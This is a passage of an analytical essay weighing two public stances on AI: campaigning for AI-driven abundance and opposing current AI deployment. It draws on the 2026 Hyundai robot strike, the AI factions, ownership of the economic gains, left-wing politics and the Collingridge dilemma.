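# Promoting AI Abundance or Opposing AI Deployment: Which Public Stance Achieves More

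## What the disagreement is about

People who want artificial intelligence (AI) to turn out well disagree about what to say in public. Some campaign for a future in which AI makes goods, medical care and knowledge cheap and plentiful. Others campaign against the AI systems that companies are selling and installing now, and against the data centers that run them. Many people do some of both, but the two campaigns compete for the same attention and goodwill, and they lead to different advice about what to do with a particular AI system.

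Hyundai's workers in South Korea faced that decision in 2026. Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the humanoid robot Atlas. Hyundai plans to build up to 30,000 of the robots a year by 2028, with more than 25,000 going to Hyundai and Kia plants, according to The Next Web's *Hyundai workers vote to strike over robot fears* (2026). In January the union warned that "not a single robot" could enter a worksite without its agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). By June, 92% of the union's 39,668 members had backed a strike. They also wanted higher pay, a bigger bonus and a later retirement age, as Korean car workers do most years.

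Someone who believes AI will create abundance would tell this union to accept the robots and bargain for a share of the gains. On this view, Atlas will start with the dull, heavy and dangerous jobs, and if it makes cars cheaper to build, there will be more to share. Someone who distrusts the project would tell the union to oppose the robots themselves soon, while a walkout still stops the line, because robots don't join strikes. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but the union can't push as hard as possible for both, because it has to give ground on one demand to win the other.

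The union struck on and off from July, held its first full-day strike in a decade on August 21, and reached a deal four days later. According to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), the terms were 4.1% more base pay, a bonus of 400% of base pay plus further payments, 500 new technical workers by 2028, and a later retirement age once the law allows it. On AI, the two sides agreed to discuss employment when Hyundai rolls out new businesses. Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) reports that the union valued the package at around 40 million won (about $29,000) a member and that 61.55% of those voting approved it. Hyundai said both sides now saw robots and AI as essential to the company's survival, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The World Socialist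 Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) condemns the deal in its title.

The workers got a large, fairly ordinary wage settlement and a promise of talks, so neither adviser really got the outcome they wanted. Pay was part of the negotiations from the start, and none of the reported terms ties the money to what the robots earn, so the settlement doesn't show that the union traded its veto for money.

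Besides promoting AI abundance or opposing deployment, people can ask for a say in how AI is used, whether they hope for a great deal from it or very little. In 2025 the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 workers at the American healthcare company Kaiser Permanente, bargained for a say at every stage of choosing, designing and introducing AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*.

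### Forecast, value and strategy

Arguments about AI tend to mix a forecast of what AI will do, a value judgment about whether that would be good, and a strategy for what to say about it in public. The strategy depends on audiences and timing as well as on beliefs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's change of position shows most clearly that the forecast and the value judgment are separate. In the late 1990s he expected machines to overtake human intelligence, an event that enthusiasts call the Singularity, and declared that reaching it as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life". He still expects such machines, but he now wants everyone to stop building them because he never found a way to make them safe that satisfied him. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* recounts this change in its history of the AI camps. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also expects superhuman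 AI and campaigns to stop it, according to *As AI advances doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* from The Public's Radio.

People can also want automation without supporting generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams put demands for "full automation" and a universal basic income on the cover of *Inventing the Future*, and urged the left to speed up the replacement of human labor. AlgorithmWatch's *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI* starts from that book and asks whether generative AI suits its program. The British journalist Aaron Bastani argued in 2019 for "fully automated luxury communism", but does not appear to support generative AI, according to the website Aftermath.

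A person can change strategy without changing either of the other two answers. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, posted on the forum LessWrong, a former campaign manager for New York mayor Zohran Mamdani (themayadecline, 2026) advised people who fear human extinction from AI to present their cause as a fight against corporate power. They can take that advice without revising their estimate of the risk. Bracy, who works at the progressive advocacy group TechEquity, goes further in *The Critics are Right*. She argues that whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most of the mental work people do) is close "doesn't really matter", at least politically, and that progressives need a story and a picture of a better future either way.

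That seems a little too strong, and Bracy partly concedes this when she adds that nobody can offer such a picture after declaring the technology unimportant. Strategy depends partly on forecasts. In the podcast episode *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* by Bateman and Merchant (2026), Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that if companies are only using AI as an excuse for layoffs, and the technology then fails, the trouble will probably end fairly quickly. If the technology doesn't fail, the same layoffs are the start of a longer period of trouble. His guest Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a sympathetic history of the Luddites, had argued earlier that people should ask what they want machines to do whether or not the machines can do it. Merchant is right that this is a separate question, but it still matters how much time there is to answer it.

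### The two stances

A *stance* is what a person or group argues for in public, which may differ from what they predict in private. *AI-driven abundance* is a future in which AI makes most goods and services cheap and widely available, and also the public case for pursuing that future. In an essay for The New Yorker, John Cassidy finds this language in a 2024 article by Anish Acharya, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and then in a Tesla mission statement that promised "sustainable abundance" until Elon Musk changed the adjective to "amazing". Investors have recently done a lot to promote the idea, but Srnicek and Williams show that it isn't exclusive to them.

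*Skeptical opposition* is public criticism of or resistance to AI systems that companies are now building, selling or installing. It covers two claims that need different evidence. *Capability skepticism* is the claim that AI cannot do what its makers say, or will not be able to soon. *Harm-based criticism* is the claim that AI does damage or shifts power unfairly, whether or not it works well. The same speaker often makes both claims.

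*Deployment* means putting an AI system into real use, including building the data centers it runs on. Opposition is *reactive* when it responds to a deployment already proposed or under way and offers no alternative. A bare demand for a veto over robots is reactive, but the Kaiser unions' plan for choosing AI tools jointly is not, because it offers an alternative. *Conditional optimism* is the view that a good outcome is possible, but only if people take particular steps. Bracy comes close to this view when she asks for a story about what AI could be "if we do it right".

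Opponents of a technology can achieve four kinds of result: *stopping* its use, *delaying* it, *reshaping* how people use it, and *compensating* the people who lose out. Timing matters because of *entrenchment*, the point at which daily life depends so heavily on a technology that it is hard to change. Hyundai's union still has some leverage over how the company introduces the Atlas robot, but it will have less once the company has planned its production lines around it.

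### Four meanings of "productive"

Early in 2026, two writers disagreed about how the American left was handling AI, but they judged it by different standards. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argued that left-wing intellectuals had dismissed AI as autocomplete and so dropped out of serious discussion of it. Merchant replied with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, citing polls that show public worry about AI, state laws with majority support, and blocked data centers. Neither argument refutes the other, because people can block a data center even if they misunderstand the technology.

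A stance can be productive by changing what companies build or what governments permit. It can also move people to act, such as by voting, striking, donating or attending a zoning meeting. It can be right, meaning that its predictions come true. And it can improve public debate, so that people argue about the actual choices with better information, whichever side they take.

A public stance can easily move people without changing policy or being correct. Jacob Coxon quit the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there, and warned that AI could end humanity. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that his warning drew 142 million views on X and that members of Congress were calling for new rules within two days. The warning was extraordinarily successful at moving people, but calling for rules does not enact them, and the number of views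 has no bearing on whether Coxon is right. An accurate forecast can also go unread for years.

### Who takes part

The most useful guide to the American participants is *The AI Factions* (2026) by Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute. It sorts them into six groups. The table describes five of them, with some names and history from Justen. It omits the Pragmatists, who work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

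| Faction | Who is in it | What it believes or fears | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | AI means abundance; regulation protects big incumbents and helps China | Faster building, and one federal law in place of state laws |
| AI Safety | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers; extinction-risk campaigners | Advanced AI could be catastrophic | Binding rules for the leading labs; some members want a halt |
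| AI Ethics | Researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini | Biased systems and exploited data workers; lately also energy, water and copyright | Attention to present harms ahead of speculative ones |
| AI Populists | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | The problem is who controls AI | Limits on data centers; making AI-industry money a liability for politicians |
| MAGA Populists | Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene, many voters near data centers | Lost jobs, harm to children, threats to family and faith | Room for states to regulate AI |

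Only the Tech Right makes abundance its main public message. In an earlier edition of the guide, Gage observed that the AI Populists start from the question "who has power?", while every other faction starts from an answer to "what is AI?" The Populists can therefore work together without agreeing on a forecast. According to the same edition, "safety" means preventing extinction to one faction and preventing discrimination to another.

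Companies, unions and politicians don't fit neatly into the factions. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the Tech Right's campaign network, while Anthropic, which sells a competing product, gave $40 million to a group on the safety side. Organized labor says workers need what the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* calls "countervailing power" as employers bring in AI, and a union can use that power to refuse AI or to demand compensation for accepting it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Senator Ted Cruz is one of the most vocal advocates in Washington for beating China in the AI race, but he also called the risks "dangerous and frightening" the week Coxon resigned.

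### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI is now a powerful and widely used technology, and many of its users find it unremarkable. VandeHei and Allen contrast a mid-career manager, who uses it to search and to tidy up emails, with an Anthropic employee who spends all day watching models beat the most optimistic benchmarks. The employee knows more about what AI can do, since the labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, but the manager knows more about what an ordinary office does with it. Transformer notes that ChatGPT spread faster than any earlier consumer technology, and critics no longer dispute the basics. Even Merchant, a harsh critic of AI, says there is little controversy over whether it can write code, and illustrators, translators and copywriters have told him about the paid work they lost to it. He considers it an open question how far automation will spread through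 the average office and how much harm it will do.

### "It doesn't work" and "it will kill us"

People who call AI a fraud and people who call it a threat to the species make nearly opposite forecasts, though they can look like allies because both dislike the companies and want less of the product. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, treats the prospect of superintelligence as Silicon Valley hype resting on cult-like beliefs, and objects that mainstream discussion takes AI's world-changing importance as settled. Soares takes the prospect of superintelligence literally, which is why he wants its development stopped. Critics in the first group therefore interpret an AI executive's warning that the technology might destroy the world as marketing, while those in the second take it as an admission of danger.

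Each new thing that AI can do therefore weakens the case that it is fake, which the journalist Casey Newton summed up in 2024 as "AI is fake and sucks", and makes the extinction case more pressing. A product that fails embarrassingly does the reverse. The remedies also differ. If AI is a con, the main job is to tell people so and wait for the money to run out, which, as Transformer fairly points out, leaves nothing to regulate or prepare for. Waiting is the worst available plan if AI is dangerous because it works.

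Harm-based criticism doesn't depend on either forecast, though it is easy to mistake for a confused mixture of the two. AI can replace workers whose jobs it does badly if buyers will accept lower quality. Transformer mocks critics such as the novelist Cory Doctorow for saying that bosses are firing productive workers and replacing them with "janky AI", as if that were a contradiction. Merchant describes illustrators who earned part of their living from companies' internal artwork and lost that work to images perhaps 60 or 70 percent as good, because nobody outside the company would ever see them. The illustrators lost as much income as they would have if the images had been excellent. Merchant also doubts that splitting critics into two camps is useful, since even those who call AI useless have to deal with managers who are using it.

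He has a point where the critics want the same thing. A person who thinks AI is worthless and a person who thinks it is lethal can vote against the same data center without discussing their reasons. Researchers worried about present harms and those worried about future ones have still been at odds for years, partly over which problem deserves attention first, though Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the conflict "apparent" and "perceived". The differences become clear when someone offers the critics a concession. A law requiring the leading labs to test their models for catastrophic behavior would give the extinction-risk campaigner much of what they want, but Maréchal could reasonably see it as another official endorsement of the hype. A more reliable chatbot would address one of the capability skeptic's complaints but give Soares a new reason to worry.

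## The case for promoting a future of AI abundance

People have argued for a public campaign about AI abundance in company essays, socialist manifestos and forum posts, mostly without setting the argument out in steps. In steps, it looks like this:

1. AI can sharply cut the cost of things people value.
2. Whether most people benefit depends on choices that are still open.
3. People steer toward futures they can picture.
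4. So describing a good future does more than resisting a bad one.

Someone could believe the first three steps and still think that blocking a data center does more good than publishing an inspiring essay. Supporting the last step requires comparing the two kinds of campaign, which most advocates of abundance never do.

### Who wants abundance, and on what terms

*Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published in October 2024, is the fullest version of this case from a company leader. In it, he asks what the world might gain in the five to ten years after the arrival of AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He pictures millions of copies of such a system working as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and guesses that they could defeat most diseases, vastly improve the treatment of mental illness and help lift billions of people out of poverty. He is describing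 what happens "if everything goes right", and he is much less sure of his predictions about democracy and work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has moved toward the same conditional tone. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with those two things and good governance "we can theoretically have anything else". A year later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan for OpenAI, compared AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. It warned that a good future "will not happen automatically", because a new technology can concentrate power or spread it.

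Marc Andreessen thinks abundance depends much less on choice. In the manifesto he posted in October 2023, he argued that technological progress powered by free markets will invariably make society better, according to VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Miessler's *Extracted Wisdom Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimism Manifesto* summarizes the program as making everyone rich and everything cheap and abundant, and lists its enemies, including stagnation, central planning and socialism. If Andreessen is right, premise 2 is nearly false, because the benefits will arrive unless people obstruct them, and the purpose of campaigning is to overcome that obstruction.

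In *Superagency* (2025), LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and writer Greg Beato argue that companies should release AI early and widely, so that millions of people can find out what it is good for and developers can correct it as they go.

Left-wing writers want much the same technology under different ownership. Alex Williams told AlgorithmWatch that the full automation he and Nick Srnicek called for would mean putting AI under the people's control, presumably through the state or a supranational body. Aaron Bastani's luxury communism rests on the hope that automation and solar power will make labor and energy so cheap that a society can provide basic necessities for free. In *The left needs its own version of techno-optimism*, Fontanella-Khan (2025) introduced a Guardian series on what "tech for the 99%" might look like. She points out that the left used to have plenty of such ideas. Karl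 Marx was so keen on technology that people call him Promethean, and in the 1970s the feminist Shulamith Firestone imagined that artificial wombs and automated housework would free women. She thinks today's left-wing leaders are good at confronting tech billionaires but lack their own program for science.

The political analyst Ruy Teixeira makes a similar complaint on economic grounds. He argues that the left should have embraced fast technical progress because it raises productivity and living standards. Cold War Daily's *Why does the left cede technological progress to the libertarians?* (2025) reprints the passage and replies that the left had lost its faith in technology by about 1973, after the oil crisis and the failure of American technology to win the war in Vietnam.

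Some people who fear AI also want more hopeful writing about it. Rudolf and Florence, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who study AI risk publish, noticed that visions of AI's benefits had shrunk as the technology got closer. Some safety researchers were too busy trying to prevent extinction to write them, and people in policy avoided grand talk because it made them look weird. That left such visions to "effective accelerationists", an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Rudolf and Florence agree with the movement that growth and energy matter a great deal, but object that its followers worship the "thermodynamic will of the universe" instead of caring about human well-being.

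### What an optimist has to believe

Philosophers have written little about what these people have in common. Danaher tries to address this in *Techno-Optimism*, where he defines techno-optimism as the stance that the good "prevails over the bad", now or in the future, and that technology does much to bring this about. A stance, for him, is a set of beliefs and attitudes that someone commits to over time, whether or not they argue for them in public.

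Danaher chose the word "prevails" deliberately. If life is grim for everyone and then each person gets an extra ice cream every week, the world has improved, but he doesn't think this entitles anyone to optimism. In a reply to the paper, the philosopher Peter Königs explains that Danaher rejects a definition of optimism as the view that technology makes the world better, and accepts one on which it also makes the world good.

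An optimist needs four premises to defend this. The facts premise describes how things are or will be, and the value premise gives the standards for judging them. The evaluation premise is that, by those standards, the good outweighs the bad. The technology premise is that technology is a large part of the reason. A strong optimist believes that the good will certainly outweigh the bad by a wide margin and that technology is enough to bring this about, while a weak one believes that the good might narrowly outweigh the bad, with technology's help. Danaher concludes that nobody can defend the strong forms, but that a modest form may be defensible if it relies on human agency, meaning people's power to affect what happens.

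The factual case for AI abundance rests only partly on AI's ability to make things cheap. It also rests on past progress. Steven Pinker, whom Danaher treats as the leading example of an optimist about the present, argues that health, poverty and much else have improved greatly over the past 250 to 300 years, but those gains don't show that AI will continue them. The values behind the case are also open to dispute, and Amodei concedes that his vision contains political choices that some people will reject. Danaher adds that optimism about machines is most credible when it depends on having the right institutions to select and test them, a view close to conditional optimism and far from Andreessen's.

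### Cheap thinking and cheap things

The first premise relies on the cost of intelligence falling. Altman expects that once machines build data centers, the cost of intelligence will drop close to the cost of the electricity that runs it. Anything people make mostly by thinking should then become very cheap.

Amodei applies this to biology, asking readers to imagine AI as a biologist who designs experiments, runs them through lab robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year that opens up a whole field, such as CRISPR gene editing, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks they could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. CRISPR is his best evidence. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defense system it comes from,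 but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes, a delay that more cleverness might well have eliminated.

Intelligence helps less with the steps that come afterwards. Amodei himself acknowledges that cells grow at their own pace, some data doesn't exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits hold back even finished inventions.

The same limits apply to prices. Suppose that design, paperwork and management make up a fifth of the price of a house, and that AI does all of it for free. The house gets 20% cheaper, but the land, timber and builders cost the same as before. Robots may eventually replace the builders, and Rudolf and Florence may be right that there is no fundamental obstacle to good robots, only a lot of engineering and data collection. But AI can't make more land in the middle of a city.

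So the premise is strong for software, tutoring and the early stages of drug research, and weaker for housing and hands-on care. How much that matters depends on what "abundance" means. Albert Wenger, an investor who favors abundance, distinguishes it from sufficiency on his blog Continuations. A society reaches sufficiency when it has enough to meet everyone's needs, even if it hasn't worked out how to do so. Abundance means also meeting people's wants, which may have no limit. Wenger complains that the current debate keeps confusing what a technology could do with what people get.

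### Who owns the gains

An economy can double its output without raising the typical person's income. Suppose five people earn a total of $200,000 a year, and one of them owns the machines. AI then doubles what they produce, but wages stay the same and the whole gain goes to the owner as profit. These incomes are adjusted for prices, so they already account for any savings from cheaper goods.

| Person | Before AI | Output doubles | Output doubles, with a tax on the gain |
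|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| C (the median) | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| E (the owner) | 60 | 260 | 220 |
| Total | 200 | 400 | 400 |

Average income doubles from 40 to 80, but C, who has the middle income, gains nothing. In the last column, the government takes 50, a quarter of the total gain, and shares it equally among all five people. C's income rises by 25%, and E still has more than three times as much as before. The machines are the same in both cases, so the difference in incomes is entirely due to politics.

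Amodei, one of the most prominent optimists, expects something like the middle column by default. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he suggested that AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year. At 10%, output doubles in a little over seven years. He also repeated his warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he can imagine personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars. John D. Rockefeller, the richest American of his age, had a fortune equal to about 2% of the country's annual output, a share Elon Musk had already passed when Amodei was writing.

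Optimists have some good replies, and the simplest is that competition spreads part of the gains. If several companies can make the same product cheaply, none of them can keep the price high, so customers get the savings. Amodei points to cell phones, which only the rich could afford at first and most people now own. This argument works for goods like phones and medicines. It works less well if one company controls the supply, or if most of C's income goes to rent.

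Voters might also insist on a share of the gains from AI. Khosla Ventures' *AI*, an essay by the investor Vinod Khosla, predicts that AI will eventually eliminate most jobs and argues that income redistribution can prevent the resulting misery. He suggests that if growth rose from 2% to 5% a year, governments could build up "transition funds" like Norway's oil fund. At 5%, an economy doubles in about 14 years instead of 35, so governments would have a good deal to put into these funds. He is confident that redistribution can happen because capitalism in the West operates "by permission of democracy and its voters".

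But Amodei worries about that permission. He thinks democracy rests partly on the economy needing most people to work, and that once it doesn't, a few very rich people could control policy. Khosla's answer therefore depends on voters acting while they still have some power over the people they want to tax. Amodei supports progressive taxation, possibly aimed specifically at AI companies, and tells billionaires they will get "a bad version designed by a mob" if they don't back a good one.

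All of this is compatible with the second premise, that the outcome depends on choices. But it refutes the assumption that cheap production automatically leads to general prosperity, so an honest campaign for abundance has to talk about tax and ownership as well as cures for cancer.

### Why left-wing parties haven't taken it up

If the outcome depends on who owns the machines, left-wing parties should be the most vocal advocates of abundance. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch looked for such advocacy in 2025 and found very little. Bernie Sanders wanted a four-day week paid for by a tax on robots. Germany's Social Democrats wrote in 2024 that productivity gains from digital technology should shorten working hours, then dropped the sentence from their platform the next year. Die Linke, further to the left, asked on page 58 of its 60-page manifesto for the benefits of AI and robotics to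 be "shared fairly".

Tobias Woelki, a Die Linke official who works on digital policy, told Kayser-Bril that the party campaigned on algorithmic discrimination, surveillance and software that manages workers because these issues were more tangible, though it has since broadened its focus to ownership and power. Its initial choice makes sense, because voters know what the problem is when software manages them unfairly, but they don't yet feel the lack of a dividend from a publicly owned AI.

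Kayser-Bril's own explanation is that generative AI can't replace workers on any meaningful scale, so there are no gains to share. He cites European productivity, which has fallen since 2020. This is weak evidence, because a pandemic and an energy crisis hit Europe in the same years. The claim is also out of date. By January 2026, according to Amodei, AI was writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers at Anthropic.

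His other argument is stronger. Williams and Woelki both told AlgorithmWatch that a left-wing vision has to start from the fact that the AI industry is above all a financial enterprise. On this view, nobody can distribute AI's gains without its harms, and Kayser-Bril suggests comparing public ownership of AI to public ownership of nuclear waste rather than nuclear energy. A German party also can't easily promise its voters a share of an American company.

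Other people on the left draw opposite conclusions from similar criticisms. Mullally (2023), who writes for the think tank Autonomy, accepts most of what the pessimists say about cryptocurrency and the power of Amazon and Google, but calls these "easy, incomplete truths". He argues that technologies come out of political struggles and contain parts that the left can use. In *I have always seen myself as 'progressive'*, Lewis (2026) describes watching Amodei present his vision to politicians in Canberra and deciding that it was time to slow AI down.

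### Pictures of the future, and the people who draw them

Amodei comes close to the third premise when he writes that fear can motivate people but is "not enough: we need hope as well". Danaher offers a possible reason. If a good future is possible and human effort can make it more likely, optimism may encourage that effort. This reasoning is sound only if optimism makes people work. A person who hears that AI will cure cancer may decide to help or to wait for the cure. Psychologists have tested this directly in experiments on utopian thinking.

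Rudolf and Florence argue that dwelling on disaster can help cause it. They cite the father of Oedipus, who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. As a modern example, they note that Altman has said he became interested in AI through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning people about it. They also point out that AI systems learn how AI behaves from what people write, including stories in which it turns on its makers.

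The story about Altman suggests that people move toward whatever future seems vivid and important, even when the speaker warns them against it, so it doesn't favor hopeful visions over warnings. An appealing account of superintelligence might recruit more people to build it than Yudkowsky did.

A picture of the future can also leave out the people whose work supports it. To show that life without work can be good, Rudolf and Florence describe Victorian high society, with its balls, gardening and amateur science. These Victorians had servants, so the example shows that leisure can be pleasant, but not that everyone can have it. Rudolf and Florence are still right that people want something to look forward to. An essay in The Point's *Beyond Equality* calls the tech elite's dreams of interplanetary immortality "terrifying", but its author admits that they meet a human need to strive for something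 and asks where the left would find its own version.

Most of the vivid descriptions of AI abundance come from people who sell AI. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says that universal prosperity may need governments to consider new economic models, and will need "huge amounts of AI infrastructure". He attributes OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power to its belief in universal prosperity. The infrastructure is already being built, but sharing the prosperity is still only a suggestion to governments. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer", even though its writer strongly favors growth and abundance. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is ruder and compares his visions to a teenager's first science-fiction novel.

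Amodei said little about AI's benefits before 2024, partly because he thought companies that talk about them "can come off like propagandists".

Optimists can reply that people who profit from a claim may still be telling the truth. Electric companies made money from electric light, and their customers benefited from it. It is more useful to check whether people promoting a vision would give up anything to achieve it. Amodei would, to some extent. He supports taxes that could fall on his own company, and he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But he also says that bans on data centers miss the real problems. He may be right, though bans are also the remedy that would hurt Anthropic soonest.

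### When safety comes first on the list

Nearly all of these visions assume that the machines will do what people want. Amodei openly limits his account to what a well-behaved AI would do, and covers AI that misbehaves in his writing on risk. On Continuations, Wenger complains that the usual abundance story treats alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals that people intend, as already solved, and so leaves out how much power the machines would have. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Altman of telling people that everything will be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

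In 2025 Altman proposed a sensible order: solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and available to everyone. That order had become harder to keep by June 2026, when Altman and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's researchers will need AI systems to help them solve alignment, and that the company is trying to build an automated AI researcher. OpenAI therefore plans to build more capable AI partly to learn how to make capable AI safe. Altman and Pachocki also called for an international organization that could slow the most advanced development when necessary, which suggests the company may not think the problem is under control.

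Optimists answer this objection in incompatible ways. Amodei treats safety work as part of the abundance program because he thinks the risks are the only thing between humanity and a very good future. Rudolf and Florence also say the risks include human extinction, and they see a hopeful vision as a reason to be careful because there is more to lose. Khosla Ventures publishes nearly the opposite advice. Khosla wants far more money for safety research, but he thinks falling behind China is a much greater danger than AI escaping human control. He also thinks there will probably be several AIs, which are unlikely to all turn on humanity at once. Having several AIs is less reassuring if companies train them in similar ways, because they could then share the same faults.

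### Does describing beat resisting?

The best argument against the final step comes from Amodei. He explained in 2024 that Anthropic would keep talking mostly about risks because of what he called leverage. Powerful market forces are already producing many of the benefits of AI, so promoting them changes little. The risks "are not predetermined", so talking about them might change a lot. If he is right, a person who wants abundance should usually spend their time on the risks that could prevent it.

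This argument doesn't cover the things that no company has a reason to sell, and a campaign for abundance is most useful when it asks for those. Markets will pay for new drugs, but there is little profit in making sure that the poorest people receive them. Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, twice the rate of the fastest East Asian economies in the late twentieth century. At that rate, an income of $2,000 a head, roughly the average in sub-Saharan Africa, would reach about $12,400 in ten years. He says this won't happen by default. Someone has to make the case for it and ask for the money, and the same is true of the last column in the table of five incomes.

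Amodei's own account of history suggests that resistance can still work. He says that movements against technology have been "more bark than bite", since most people end up buying the thing they complained about. But he makes an exception for technologies that need a collective political decision, such as nuclear power, which opponents did hold back. AI depends partly on such decisions, because companies often need a town's permission to build a data center, even though people can use chatbots without their neighbors' approval.

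## The case for opposing AI as it is now deployed

People who try to change what companies build or what governments permit oppose AI in different ways. Some doubt that it works, some object to the harm it does, some refuse to use it, and some demand a say over who controls it.

### Four kinds of opposition

Capability skeptics say AI can't do what its makers claim. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna, a linguist and a sociologist, argue that "AI" is a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation. These include programs that make decisions about bail or loans, match faces to photographs, recommend films, or transcribe speech, as well as chatbots and image generators. They think the shared name is harmful because people can hardly help imagining a mind behind fluent language, and the name then leads them to trust quite different programs, such as one that decides who gets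 social benefits. They advise talking about automation instead and asking exactly which task a machine is taking over. They accept some tools, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the most scrutiny, because these perform narrow tasks and are well tested.

Other capability skeptics go further. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) argues that a language model only strings together likely words, so meaning can play no part in its output, and that every existing AI system is useful only within its own domain. He may be right about meaning, but a program that understands nothing can still write code that runs, as Anthropic's engineers have found.

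Harm-based criticism of AI doesn't depend on the technology failing. In the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) say their case against the industry holds "whether or not the technology even works well". They would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society than whether ChatGPT is useful.

Some of the harms these critics describe come from software that works badly. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in January 2020 because a search of 49 million photos had matched his driver's license to a still from a video of somebody else stealing. Other harms come from software that works as intended. Bender and Hanna also describe apps that turn a photo of a classmate into fake pornography, and the AI Now Institute describes software that sets a different price for each shopper. The better that software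 predicts what someone will pay, the more they pay. Better AI would therefore prevent some of these harms and make others worse.

AI can also harm people who never encounter it. In Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), the activist Astra Taylor warns that companies are funding much of the AI build-out with circular debt, and that this could cause a crash like the one in 2008.

Refusing to use AI is a way to act on any of these claims. According to HASTAC's *CBR* (2026), a review of the last chapter of *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna treat refusal as a political duty shared by everyone in a position to resist. A professor with a permanent job can ban chatbots from a seminar, but a call-center worker usually can't refuse the software on their screen. On this argument, people who can refuse safely should do so partly for those who can't.

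One person's abstention makes almost no difference to a company with hundreds of millions of customers, so refusal has to be collective to have much effect. A writer whose post appears on the National Education Policy Center's site saw individual and collective refusal confused at a science-fiction convention. When the writer praised organizers in Tucson for blocking a data center linked to Amazon, a fellow panelist who liked AI replied that people shouldn't be eating beef or flying to conventions. The writer agreed that personal virtue won't solve the climate crisis, but pointed out that the organizers had stopped a construction project, not just changed their own habits.

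Finally, some opponents want a say over who controls AI. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025), named after the English textile workers who smashed machines, argues that society shouldn't let corporations, alone or together with the government, dictate how it uses AI. The essay calls for lawmakers to regulate AI's deployment as well as its development, much as they already use zoning and environmental reviews. It also calls for rules on how employers may monitor workers and where software may replace human decision-makers. It suggests that journalists write "error" instead of "hallucination", the industry's word for false output, because people can measure and regulate error rates. Google and Microsoft, which the essay criticizes for pushing AI into schools, both donate to Brookings.

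*Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto, 2026) argues that the industry's plans rely on workers having little power, so asking politely might not be enough. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, has drawn a similar lesson from years of working on government policy. In the institute's *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*, she says that policy will fail unless people build power from below, and that AI has to matter to them because it affects their material lives.

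Politicians took up the demand in 2026. In October, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, told the People's AI Assembly that the rapid rollout of AI is not inevitable, according to the AI Now Institute (2026), which co-hosted the meeting. In *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026), the New York politician Alex Bores says that even the questions about AI are still "up for grabs". People who are excited about AI can make this demand as easily as people who hate it.

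### The Collingridge dilemma

Having a say in a technology is worth most before the important decisions have been made. The best-known explanation comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

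*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Now everybody knows about the pollution, but whole suburbs are impossible to live in without a car.

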